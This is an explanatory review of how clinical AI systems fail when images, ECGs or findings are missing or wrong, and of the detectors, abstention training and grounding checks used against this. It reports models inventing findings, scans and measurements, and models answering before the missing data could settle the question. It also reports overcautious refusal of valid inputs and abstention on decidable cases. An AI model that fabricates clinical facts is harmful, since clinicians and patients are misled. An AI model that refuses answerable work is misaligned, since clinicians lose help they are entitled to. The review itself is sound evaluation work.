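The benchmark has 19,004 records from ten question sets. Five sets are medical and cover radiology, pathology, microscopy and examination questions. The others cover documents, infographics, text in photographs, university-level questions and video. Each question appears with its own image, with another from the same set, with one from a different set, and with a black image. The researchers tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

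The reported mirage rates are 57.3% to 75.0% with an ordinary prompt, 7.5% with TC-LIA alone and 5.9% to 7.2% with the ensemble. These are percentages of all records, including the quarter with the correct image, where a mirage was impossible. A model that answered every question would therefore have a mirage rate of 75%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the rates among invalid inputs, which are about 76% to 100% with the ordinary prompt, 10% with TC-LIA and 8% to 10% with the ensemble.

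The table shows the converted rates for five of the models. The middle column gives the rates when the model is prompted to classify the image first, with no detector.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Classify the image first | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99% | 81% | 8% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 100% | 100% | 8% |

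Most of the improvement in the stronger models comes from asking them to classify the image. Weak models gain little or nothing from being asked and need the separate detector.

The rates in the first column are probably higher than a clinician would encounter. The ordinary prompt told models to answer directly without explanation, and to reply with only a letter when the question had options, which left them no room to mention that the image was black. Ahmed and colleagues found that such an instruction doubled Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%.

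The detector also refuses many valid images. This is hard to see from its overall accuracy because three quarters of the test inputs were invalid. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the answering model, the ensemble refused 952 of the 3,751 valid inputs, a false abstention rate of 25%. The rate for TC-LIA alone is about a third, inferred from its published accuracy.

This would be a serious problem in a hospital, where most images are presumably the right ones. Suppose clinicians send 1,000 questions, 20 of them with another patient's image of the correct type. In the test, the ensemble let through 20% of wrong images from the same question set. If these rates carried over, it would stop 16 of the 20 wrong images and refuse about 249 of the 980 right ones. Clinicians who saw fifteen needless refusals for each justified one would probably start ignoring them.

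Chest X-rays are harder still. On ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, the ensemble let through 266 of 400 (about two thirds) wrong images drawn from the same set. TC-LIA's score ranked a matching X-ray above a mismatched one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers left ReXVQA out of the ensemble's training and tested on it, the ensemble let through about a third of all invalid inputs, including black images.

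Comparing the image with the question cannot reveal that the image belongs to another patient, unless the question mentions something peculiar to the right image. If a clinician asks whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, for example, another patient's chest X-ray contains everything needed to answer. A hospital has to rely on patient identifiers to catch this error, and the benchmark's detectors did not use them.

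Measuring the model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for examining the input. The researchers also generated several answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning, but this separated matching from mismatched pairs only slightly better than chance, with a ranking accuracy of 60.6%. A model can give the same invented answer every time, so agreement between its answers does not show that it had an image. A probe that read the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 90.3%, but hospitals that use a closed model through an API cannot run one.

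### Training a model to decline

A detector does not change the model's tendency to answer. Ahmed and colleagues developed TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), which trains the model itself to refuse invalid images.

The first stage trains only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. For each question there are five candidate images, one of them correct, and training raises the similarity between the question and the correct image relative to the rest. If *s*ₖ is the cosine similarity for candidate *k*, and candidate 0 is the correct one, the loss is

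−log [exp(*s*₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/0.2)].

When all five similarities are equal, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If the correct image has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.1, the loss falls to 0.43. A model that does not use the images cannot distinguish the candidates, so its average loss cannot be lower than 1.61.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that when images carry information about the answers, adding a related loss based on the probability of the correct answer rules out models that ignore the images. But the proof does not cover the similarity loss above, which the main recipe uses. When they trained a model with the loss from the proof, its mirage rate stayed close to the original, so the case for TIDE has to rest on the experiments.

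The second stage adds examples that ordinary training lacks. It pairs each of 3,000 training questions with its own image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The model is trained to give the usual answer when given the question's own image. It is trained to refuse the other images, stating that a black image is blank or that a wrong image does not show what the question asks about. This stage trains a small set of added weights in the language model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

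The researchers applied the recipe to ten base models and repeated it with different random seeds on three of them, for 15 configurations in all. They tested each on 1,000 new questions with the same four kinds of image. Mirage rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after it. These rates count only invalid inputs, so they need no conversion. Another language model judged the replies using a caption of the image actually shown. Comparison with human labels suggests it overcounted mirages, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

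The questions again came from ten domains, some of them medical. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the rate fell to 0.4% on black images and 3.5% on wrong images from another domain. On wrong images from the same domain, it fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. In a separate test that held out one domain at a time, the remaining mirages were most frequent on chest X-rays, where TC-LIA also did worst.

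Training again increased false abstention. Across the four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained models refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images, compared with 2.6% before training. The runs differed only in their random seed, and those with the fewest mirages refused the most valid images. This pattern was clearest in InternVL3-8B, whose second run had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but refused 44.3% of valid images. Its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A developer therefore can't assume that a published false abstention rate will hold for a new run and has to measure it each time.

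Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of a refusal less probable. On one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

### Which training examples matter

To learn which examples produce the effect, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training data and tested the resulting models on 500 questions.

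| Training examples | Mirage rate on invalid images | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Right images and black images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Right images and generic refusals | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Right, black and two random wrong images | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| All four kinds of image (TIDE) | 6.1% | 22.2% |

The generic refusal examples used the same refusal wording as TIDE's but paired a valid image with an unanswerable question. After training on them, the model produced more mirages than it had before any training, and two further training runs gave similar results. A model can learn to recognise an unanswerable question from its words alone, without learning to check the image. Training on LRV-Instruction, an existing dataset with questions about objects absent from a valid image, did little better and left a mirage rate of 73.9%.

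Training on black images taught the model to refuse only black images. It produced no mirages on them, but still answered 91.6% of the time when given a wrong image. Training on carefully chosen wrong images worked no better than training on random ones, so developers can use random mismatches, which are easy to produce.

Nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the second stage. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%, and adding it before the second stage changed the result little. This fits the explanation that mirages come from a gap in the training data, because the method works by filling that gap.

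TIDE's "blank" examples are black pictures, which the model receives as image tokens. When nobody attaches an ECG, the model receives no image tokens, and neither the training examples nor the tests covered that case. The trained model may well decline to answer then too, but what it learned from black images transferred poorly to wrong ones, which is a reason not to count on it. Code that checks the file list handles a missing ECG without any training.

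A detector can match TIDE's mirage rate on some models. Ahmed and colleagues placed one that uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, in front of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This combination had a mirage rate of 6.0% with 25.8% false abstention, while one of the TIDE models had the same mirage rate with 29.2% false abstention. The TIDE model still answered more of the valid questions correctly, 45.4% against 38.4%, because a detector can only withhold answers, not improve them. TIDE training usually did better on other models. At equal false abstention, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the detector had clearly fewer in one.

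Instructions in the prompt blocked more valid answers. Telling the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when necessary cut mirages to 7.0%, but the model also declined to answer on 38.0% of valid images. Asking it to decide first whether the image supported the question cut mirages to 0.8% but raised refusals on valid images to 71.4%.

### Systems built for ECGs

None of the ten question sets used to test TC-LIA is devoted to ECGs. Two other projects worked only with ECG data, and both changed how a system generates text from a recording.

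*ECG-R1* presents a model that accepts an ECG in two forms, the digital signal and a picture of the tracing. A hospital system may have only one of them, so the researchers removed the signal or the picture at random from half of the training examples, and sometimes swapped their order when both were present. Without this method, diagnostic accuracy was 82.0% with both forms but 36.8% with only the signal. With it, accuracy was 80.3% with both and 77.9% with only the signal.

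The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If a quarter of the training examples lack the picture, they carry a quarter of the weight in the overall average loss, so their own average loss can be at most four times the overall average. A low overall average therefore guarantees a reasonable result when the picture is missing. A factor of four is a loose guarantee, and the measured accuracy is much better evidence.

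This works because the signal and the picture contain nearly the same information. With either one, the model has a real ECG to interpret, so refusing to answer would be a false abstention. But the training method never removes both forms, and the paper's tests of missing inputs also leave one in place, so the results do not show what the model would do for the patient with chest pain, who has no ECG in either form.

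Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, use the language model only to turn a selected set of diagnoses into readable prose. The language model never receives the ECG. A separate neural network reads the signal and assigns a probability to each of 23 diagnostic categories, including a normal ECG, and the system selects the set of diagnoses for review.

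The selection uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold on ECGs with known diagnoses. The aim is to keep the expected miss rate, meaning the average share of an ECG's true diagnoses that the set omits, below a chosen limit *α*. If the average miss rate on *n* calibration ECGs is *R*, the threshold must satisfy

(*nR* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 1,000 calibration ECGs and a limit of 10%, *R* can be at most 9.91%. The small margin allows for the chance that the next ECG is worse than the calibration examples.

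The system also looks up the ten most similar ECGs in the training data. If the network gives a diagnosis probability *p*, and its support among these similar ECGs is *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the diagnosis enters the set when

(1 − *p*) + 0.8(1 − *s*) ≤ *t*,

where *t* is the calibrated threshold. On the test data, with a limit of 10%, the sets missed 10.2% of true diagnoses on average and contained 2.86 diagnoses each. Leaving out the similar ECGs gave almost the same miss rate with sets of 2.92, so the lookup helped only slightly.

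Ordinary code then writes a plain report that lists the diagnoses in the set and contains no measurements. The language model rewrites this report, and a validator rejects the new version if it contains a diagnosis outside the set or text that looks like a measurement, such as an interval in milliseconds. After a rejection, the language model tries once more under stricter instructions. If that version is also rejected, the clinician receives the plain report. The rule against measurements also excludes correct ones, so a clinician who wants the heart rate has to get it elsewhere.

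The validator compares the text with the set, not with the ECG, so it cannot correct the neural network. In the paper's worked case, the set contained all four reference diagnoses plus a lateral heart attack that the reference did not list. Only one of the ten similar ECGs had that diagnosis, but the validator would have passed a report that mentioned it. Pham and colleagues do not report how often the validator rejected a draft, so it is unclear how much it adds to the instructions the language model already had.

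The 10% limit is also an average over all diagnoses, so the system could meet it while missing a rare and dangerous condition far more than 10% of the time. Pham and colleagues suggest setting separate limits for different diagnoses in future work. The guarantee requires new ECGs to resemble those used for calibration, and ECGs from another hospital or machine may not.

If no recording arrives, the neural network has no input and the program has no report for the language model to rewrite. This prevents the mirage in the chest pain case, as long as developers don't substitute a row of zeros for the missing signal. The program does not check whose recording it received, so an ECG filed under the wrong name would still produce diagnoses and a report that passes the validator.

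## Findings the record does not mention

Code can list the files in a prompt and establish that none of them is an ECG, but it has no comparable list of what a written note contains. The chest pain patient's note opens without error and belongs to the right person, but it does not mention anticoagulants (blood thinners). Suppose it also does not mention coughing blood, which can be a sign of a clot in the lung, another cause of chest pain. A model summarizing the note could easily write that the patient takes no anticoagulants and has not coughed blood. A doctor who believed this might start an anticoagulant in someone already taking one.

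### Unknown, absent and normal

A finding is unknown if nobody recorded it, absent if someone looked for it and it was not there, and normal if someone measured it and the result was within the expected range.

| What the record contains | State | What a model may report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about coughing blood | Unknown | The note does not mention coughing blood |
| "No coughing of blood" | Absent | The note records no coughing of blood |
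| "Troponin T 9 ng/L (limit 14)" | Normal | The troponin was within the laboratory's range |
| "Troponin sent, result awaited" | Unknown | The troponin result is not yet available |

"No mention of coughing blood" means that the symptom does not appear in the note. A reader can conclude that the patient has not coughed blood only if someone asked about it and would have written down a yes.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients with chest pain have coughed up blood, and clinicians asked 600 of the 1,000 about it and recorded the answers. If the decision to ask was unrelated to the symptom, about 20 of the 400 who were not asked have coughed up blood. A system that treats a missing answer as a no would give those 20 the same entry as the 570 patients who said they had not.

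What clinicians ask and measure depends on how ill the patient seems, so the gaps in a record are not random. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that predicts whether heart patients in intensive care will deteriorate within 12 hours. Boulanger refitted the system using only 29 inputs about how staff had documented and managed each patient. Of these, 21 marked whether a measurement was missing, and none was a measurement of the patient's body. The refitted system ranked a period before a deterioration above an uneventful period 76.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the full set of inputs and 50% for chance.

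One likely reason is that staff order more tests when they are worried. Another is that sicker patients need closer monitoring. Boulanger's data cannot separate these two explanations. Either way, a system that fills each gap with a normal value discards useful information and adds a false measurement.

Software can also lose the distinction after receiving the data. Boulanger's system asks Claude, a language model, to explain each alert and gives it the five inputs that most affected the risk score. The code that prepared this list removed the "missing" label and put everything under the heading "Top physiological drivers". In 23% of the 180 alerts he tested, the most influential input was a marker for a missing measurement, which the list presented to Claude as a fact about the patient's body. Boulanger has corrected the labels but has not repeated the test.

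### Rules that treat silence as a no

The closed-world assumption treats whatever is not stated as false. It works for a railway timetable because the timetable is complete, so if it lists no train at 3 a.m., there is none. A patient's record is almost never complete in this sense.

Many rule-based programs nevertheless make this assumption. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn cancer guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for England and Wales, into rules a computer can run. The model extracts the medical terms from the guideline, defines the relations between them, and writes the rules in a logic language called answer set programming. It then converts a written description of each patient into a list of facts, and a conventional program called a solver applies the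 rules to those facts.

One of the example rules in their prompts covers patients with an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice, the yellowing of the skin that a blocked bile duct can cause:

```
offer("pancreatic_protocol_ct") :-
  have("pancreatic_abnormalities"),
  not have("jaundice").
```

In this rule, `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the solver cannot derive the fact from what it has. Logicians call this negation as failure. One test patient is a 63-year-old man with abdominal pain and diabetes whose CT scan showed an abnormal pancreas. His description does not mention jaundice, so the solver would treat him as having none and offer the scan.

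Assuming that the patient has no jaundice would do little harm here, because another example rule offers the same scan to patients with obstructive jaundice. But it could affect the order of treatment, because the guideline recommends the scan before draining the bile duct, and a recommendation that assumes no jaundice gives no reason to mention drainage.

Gupta and colleagues name the closed-world assumption as a limitation. They want clinicians to check that the facts given to the solver distinguish absent, unknown and explicitly negated conditions. The rule language could do part of this work, since it has another form of negation, written with a minus sign, that holds only when a fact is explicitly false. The example could become:

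```
offer("pancreatic_protocol_ct") :-
  have("pancreatic_abnormalities"),
  -have("jaundice").

ask("jaundice") :-
  have("pancreatic_abnormalities"),
  not have("jaundice"),
  not -have("jaundice").
```

The solver now offers the scan under this rule only if the record states that the patient has no jaundice. If the record doesn't make clear whether the patient has jaundice, the solver produces a question for the clinician. The drawback is that there can be many questions, because a guideline can depend on dozens of findings and a typical note covers only some of them. Some questions would also be pointless, such as the one about jaundice if the clinician only wanted to know whether to order the scan.

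In a test on 20 descriptions of patients with pancreatic cancer, an average of 89.4% of the system's recommendations were correct, and it made 76.6% of those it should have made. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing or extra patient facts, not to faulty rules. If the language model overlooks a sentence about jaundice, or if nobody recorded jaundice, the solver treats it as absent and gives no warning.

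The scores may miss some errors of this kind, because the reference recommendations depend on how clinicians applied the guideline to the same short descriptions. If the clinicians also assumed there was no jaundice when a description did not mention it, the system's answer would count as correct.

### Requiring a quotation for every finding

A form that offers only "yes" and "no" for coughing blood has no correct option for the chest pain patient, whose record does not mention it. Developers can instead have the model fill in a fixed set of fields, marking each finding "present", "absent" or "not documented". A measurement field can accept a value with its unit or "not documented".

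The extra option does not guarantee that the model will use it. Developers can therefore require a verbatim quotation from the note for every finding the model marks as present or absent, and have ordinary code check it:

1. The model gives the status of each finding and copies the words that support it.
2. The code searches the note for those words. It ignores differences in spacing and line breaks, but not in wording.
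3. If the words are there, the code stores the finding with a link to their position in the note and the note's date and author.
4. If they are not, the code withholds the finding and marks it as unverified.

"Unverified" is a better label than "not documented" in the last step, because the model may have misquoted a sentence that is in the note. For example, if the model reports that the chest pain patient takes no anticoagulants and quotes "denies anticoagulant use", but those words are not in the note, the code withholds the claim. This check requires no medical knowledge.

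The check shows only that the quoted words are in the note. "No coughing of blood" contains the words "coughing of blood", so a model could mark the symptom as present, quote those three words and pass the check. Requiring the whole sentence would let a reader notice the mistake, but the code would still accept it. It would also accept "Return at once if you cough blood", which is advice, and "Father treated for coughing blood", which is about someone else. Another model or a person has to judge whether the quoted sentence supports the finding.

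An accurate quotation can also be out of date. Clinicians often start a new note by copying the previous one, so "not on anticoagulants" may have been true in March and still appear in an October note, after the patient started taking one. Code can compare the sentence with earlier notes to find when it first appeared, but it can't determine whether the clinician checked it again before leaving it in.

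When a model marks a finding as not documented, there is no quotation to check. If the note reads "haemoptysis: nil" (no coughing up of blood) and the model marks the symptom this way, checking quotations will not reveal the error. Searching the note for synonyms would catch some of these omissions. Such omissions are often less dangerous than invented answers because the clinician can ask the patient again, but an overlooked drug allergy could cause serious harm.

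### Tracing every number to an input

Numbers are easier to check than words because code can extract and compare them. Boulanger's system does this with the three-sentence explanations that Claude writes for its alerts. The code extracts every number in the text and looks for a matching value in the prompt, allowing for rounding and for a fraction restated as a percentage. It then computes the share of numbers that match:

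grounding score = matched numbers ÷ all numbers in the text.

If the score is below 0.90, the code discards the explanation and fills in a fixed template with the risk score and the two most influential inputs. A separate check replaces any text that has the wrong number of sentences, mentions that an AI wrote it or describes the patient's demographic group.

Such a filter would reject the overstepping reply to the chest pain question. The reply gave a troponin of 31 ng/L, cited a 2025 guideline and recommended angiography within 24 hours. Only the 31 was in the prompt, so the reply would score 0.33. Without the sentence about the guideline, it would score 1.0 and pass, although it would still describe an invented ECG. The filter would not count the "V4" and "V6" in that description because it ignores digits in a term that also contains letters, such as "B12".

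The 0.90 threshold creates another gap, because an explanation with ten numbers, one of them invented, scores exactly 0.90 and passes. Boulanger argues that the threshold tolerates an incidental figure while rejecting a fabricated laboratory value, but the filter cannot distinguish between the two. Rejecting any text with an unmatched number would be safer for patient data, but would block more good explanations.

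Boulanger tested both checks on 180 explanations generated from the records of intensive care patients. The checks rejected seven, all wrongly. The demographic check rejected four because they contained the word "white" in "white blood cell count". In the other three, Claude had correctly stated that the prediction covered the next 12 hours, but 12 was not on the code's list of supplied values. An earlier version of the filter had treated the digits in a patient's case reference as clinical measurements.

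Boulanger reports that every time these checks rejected real output, they did so by mistake, and he does not claim a detection rate for them. The test also gave the filter little to detect, because the prompts contained the risk score and the most influential inputs but not the planned tables of vital signs and laboratory results. A developer could learn more by altering numbers in correct explanations and counting how many changes the filter catches.

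The filter compares only numbers, so it cannot detect a wrong word beside a correct value. Boulanger's software described every change in a blood result as "rising", even when the result had fallen, and the filter would pass an explanation that repeated the error. In his worked example, the fixed template also named a blood pressure trend as a cause of the patient's high risk score, when that trend had lowered the score. A safer template would list the supplied values without interpreting them.

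The model does not need to handle a measurement that already has its own field in the record. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, which describes a system developed for several hospitals in Taiwan, reports that a model used to organise vital signs sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. Even a correctly calculated average would mislead a nurse who took it for a measurement. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required nurses to confirm every handover note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now displays the vital signs directly from the record.

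They continued to use the model to summarise the text of radiology and examination reports, where they found it more reliable. That division seems sensible, since number filters are then needed only for values that the model has to mention in prose.

### How often models add to the record

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* counted how often OpenManus made up patient statements or measurements in simulated diagnostic cases. OpenManus is an agent system in which a language model works through a task in several steps. In one set of cases, it made things up 728 times, an average of 3.4 per case, and did so at least once in 97.2% of the cases.

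Another language model, Llama-4, checked the output and blocked 532 of the invented facts, or 73%. The remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases. The best modified version produced 461 invented facts. Llama-4 blocked 80% of them, and the rest affected the diagnosis in 36.0% of cases. The paper describes the problem as effectively mitigated, which seems generous when more than a third of diagnoses were still affected. If a system invents several facts per case, even a checker that blocks most of them will leave many cases with an error.

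An agent that works through a whole diagnosis has more opportunities to invent facts than a model that summarises one note, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary documentation. They also give every invention the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object to this because a clinician who acts on a fabricated treatment protocol may do more harm than one who relies on a fabricated reference. They sorted the errors of five models by how serious the consequences could be. Similarly, an invented drug allergy and an invented normal temperature should not count equally in a patient record.

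AI scribes, which draft a clinic note from a recording of the consultation, have particular difficulty with physical examinations. A doctor may listen to a patient's lungs without saying anything, so the recording does not show whether the examination took place or what the doctor heard. If the note has a heading for the lungs, "clear on both sides" is a probable continuation, and it may well be true. A scribe limited to its input has to leave the entry for the doctor to complete. A quotation check can enforce this if it searches the transcript rather than the scribe's own draft.

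Programs that write radiology reports can invent an earlier scan in much the same way. Radiologists usually compare a new scan with the previous one, so the reports used for training contain many phrases such as "unchanged since the last examination". If developers train a program on those reports but give it only the current scan, it learns to write comparisons without an earlier scan to compare. It can then describe a patient's first X-ray as unchanged. Developers can address the cause by removing such phrases from the training reports, and can also add code that rejects any comparison when the prompt contains no earlier scan or report.

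### False details already in the prompt

A model can also accept a false statement about the patient in its prompt. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *New Model, Old Risks?* by inserting a single fabricated medical detail into otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-5 adopted the detail or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding a prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.

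The prompt clearly made a large difference, but 7.67% of runs, about one in 13, still failed. That rate counts only fabricated details, so it does not measure whether the same prompt makes a model question true ones. A model could do well on this test by doubting every unusual finding, but that would make it tiresome to use.

False details can enter a hospital's system by accident, such as when a clinician mistypes a result or dictation software transcribes a drug name incorrectly. The false attachment count in Asadi and colleagues' prompts was the same kind of false detail.

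A quotation check does not help here, because the false words are in the note. The model can still avoid presenting them as fact by writing "the note records a penicillin allergy" instead of "the patient is allergic to penicillin". The first wording remains accurate even if the allergy turns out to be a mistake.

Code can look for false details that refer to things that do not exist. Allaf and Ozcan included 45 invented items in a test of 100 orthodontic questions, so any answer that elaborated on one was wrong. A hospital could compare the names of diseases, drugs and tests with a standard medical vocabulary and flag any that are not listed. This would not catch a real disease attributed to the wrong patient.

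*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* gives an idea of how much such a lookup might miss, although it concerns the model's own errors rather than planted ones. GPT-5 assigned procedure codes to reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. In 6.2% of the reports it produced non-existent codes, and in 13% it misapplied real ones. The non-existent codes were concentrated in fewer reports, so the totals were closer, at 18.8 non-existent and 15.6 misapplied codes per 100 reports. A lookup would have removed all of the non-existent codes but none of the misapplied ones.

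Developers can also tell the model to question what it receives. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, gives a prompt that instructs the model to check the request's premises, ask about missing information that could change the answer, and state its assumptions if it proceeds without that information. It also includes "Do not invent patient-specific facts." All four models tested scored higher with the prompt on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. Because the prompt combines several instructions and the benchmark gives an overall score, the result does not show how much less often the models invented findings or accepted false ones.

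The application may be able to check numbers in the note against their original source. If the note gives the chest pain patient's troponin as 310 ng/L and the laboratory system lists 31 for the same sample, code can detect the difference before the model runs. The prompt should then include both values and their sources, so that the clinician can see the conflict in the reply.

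## Whether the missing item changes the decision

A system that distinguishes unknown findings from absent ones still needs a rule for handling each unknown. It doesn't need to ask the clinician about all of them, because many of the answers wouldn't change the decision. For example, if a patient already has enough points on a risk score to need treatment, learning about one more risk factor can't change that.

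A decision is determinable when it would be the same whatever the missing items are. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise such decisions. The same missing item can matter for one decision but not for another. In the earlier pancreatic example, jaundice affected when to drain the bile duct but not which scan to order.

### The lowest and highest scores still possible

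Clinical scoring systems allow an exact test of determinability, because they award points for findings and compare the total with a threshold. Code can give every missing item its lowest possible number of points to find the minimum total, *S*min, and its highest to find the maximum, *S*max. If the threshold is *T*, the decision is determinable when

*S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*,

and undeterminable when *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max. If a score has several categories, the whole range has to fall inside one of them.

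Emergency doctors use the HEART score to estimate the risk to a patient with chest pain. It has five items (history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin), each worth 0 to 2 points. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* gives the average risk of a heart attack, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, or death within six weeks as 0.9% for low scores (0–3), 12% for moderate scores (4–6) and 65% for high scores (7 or more). According to *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians*, doctors consider patients with 3 points or fewer safe to send home.

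The 58-year-old patient gets 1 point for age and 1 for a troponin between one and three times the laboratory's limit. High blood pressure adds 1 point, or 2 if the patient has at least two more risk factors, such as diabetes and smoking. The note does not mention these. The history is worth 0 to 2 points, depending on how strongly the clinician thinks it suggests a heart problem. With the ECG also missing, the total could range from 3 to 8, which covers all three categories.

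Suppose the clinician confirms that there are no other risk factors and finds the history only slightly suspicious, which adds no points. The patient then has 3 points without the ECG and a possible total of 3–5. The category could be low or moderate, so the system must ask for the ECG. If the history is moderately suspicious, the patient has 4 points and a possible total of 4–6, which is moderate whatever the ECG shows. If the history is highly suspicious, the possible total is 5–7, and the ECG could again change the category, this time from moderate to high.

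| Points without the ECG | Possible totals | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0–3 | Low |
| 2 or 3 | 2–5 | Low or moderate |
| 4 | 4–6 | Moderate |
| 5 or 6 | 5–8 | Moderate or high |
| 7 or 8 | 7–10 | High |

The method also works for formulas that don't add up points. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, which doctors use to adjust drug doses to kidney function, gives a man's result as

(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine).

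Suppose a 60-year-old man's creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL and the clinician knows only that he weighs between 70 and 80 kg. His estimated creatinine clearance is between 78 and 89 mL/min, which is above the cut-off of 60, so the decision doesn't require his exact weight. If his creatinine were 1.4 mg/dL, the range would be 56 to 63 mL/min, and he would need to be weighed because the cut-off falls within it.

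### A settled score does not replace the ECG

A patient with 4 points still needs an ECG immediately because it may show ST elevation, which calls for urgent treatment whatever the HEART score. The score was not meant to detect this. *Prediction of major adverse cardiovascular events with two risk scales* explains that the score's developers excluded patients with ST-elevation heart attacks because the ECG already identifies them. The score can therefore be used properly only after someone has looked at an ECG.

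The problem is more dangerous when the score is low. A patient with 1 point and no ECG can reach at most 3, so the score is "low risk" even if the missing ECG would show a heart attack. Software that relied on the score alone could help send that patient home.

Leaving out troponin has better support, at least for some patients. *Chest pain in the emergency room* (Pommier, Portella and colleagues, 2026) studied the HEAR score, which is the HEART score without troponin. 36% of emergency patients scored below 2, and none of them had a major cardiac event within 45 days. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate was 0.46%.

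That cut-off matches the arithmetic, since 1 point plus at most 2 for troponin is still low risk. But the arithmetic alone would not justify skipping the test, because a patient with 1 point and a troponin ten times the limit would also score 3, and no sensible clinician would send that patient home because of the score. The justification comes from the follow-up data, which suggest that such patients are rare in this group. The HEAR score includes the ECG, so the study does not support leaving out the ECG as well.

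Developers therefore need to specify which decision they are testing. If a patient has 4 points from the other HEART items, the ECG result can't change the risk category, but the patient still needs an ECG. The code could keep a separate list of tests that each complaint requires regardless of score, with the ECG listed for chest pain.

### Answering too early and abstaining without need

When an item is missing, a model can fail by giving an answer that the missing item could change, or by abstaining when the available facts are enough to decide. ClinDet-Bench, which appeared in February 2026, measures both failures.

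Watanabe and colleagues chose 16 scoring systems that guidelines recommend, including CURB-65 for pneumonia and CHADS₂ for stroke risk, but not HEART. A physician wrote or checked 94 short cases: 32 were complete, 30 lacked some items but still had a definite answer, and 32 lacked items that could change the result. Eight models had to answer "Met", "Not met" or "Unable to determine". The researchers tested each model only on the scoring systems it could explain correctly (88% on average), so ignorance of the rules should not explain the errors.

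The models were nearly perfect on complete cases. With a prompt that asked only for the verdict, they were right on 80% to 100% of the determinable cases but did worse on the undeterminable ones, so their more common failure was answering too early. GPT-5.2 was right on only 11% of the undeterminable cases, Claude Opus 4.5 on 57% and Llama 4 Maverick, which did best, on 64%.

In one case, a 46-year-old man had acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items worth 1 point each, and a total of 3 or more means severe disease. Four items were normal and four blood results were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing results and noted that three of the four would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then answered "Not met" on the grounds that the known results were reassuring.

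Gemini's guess may well have been right, but a blood test could have settled the question. The example also shows that a model can list missing data and still assume values for them. When the researchers asked the models to think step by step, they found this kind of assumption in 102 of the 125 wrong answers (81.6%).

In another 18 errors, the model based its answer on the fact that information was missing. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a newborn's Apgar score was normal, which means at least 7 points. The findings described already added up to 7, and the missing one, muscle tone, could not lower the total. The model abstained because it could not calculate the exact score. In some of the other errors, the model instead chose a more severe verdict as a precaution.

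Asking the models to check their own work did not help. The researchers showed each model its answer in a new session and asked whether it was correct. With the plain prompt, 57% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers to undeterminable cases were right, compared with 48% of those it judged correct.

### What an instruction to be cautious achieves

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to be careful. ClinDet-Bench includes a rather extreme version of this, a cautious prompt that tells the model to think step by step and to choose "Unable to determine" if it is unsure, and warns that a mistake could put the user in prison. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the eight models.

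| Model | Undeterminable, plain prompt | Undeterminable, step by step | Undeterminable, cautious | Determinable, plain prompt | Determinable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 57% | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 60% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 50% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 73% | 86% | 81% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 73% | 69% | 80% | 72% |

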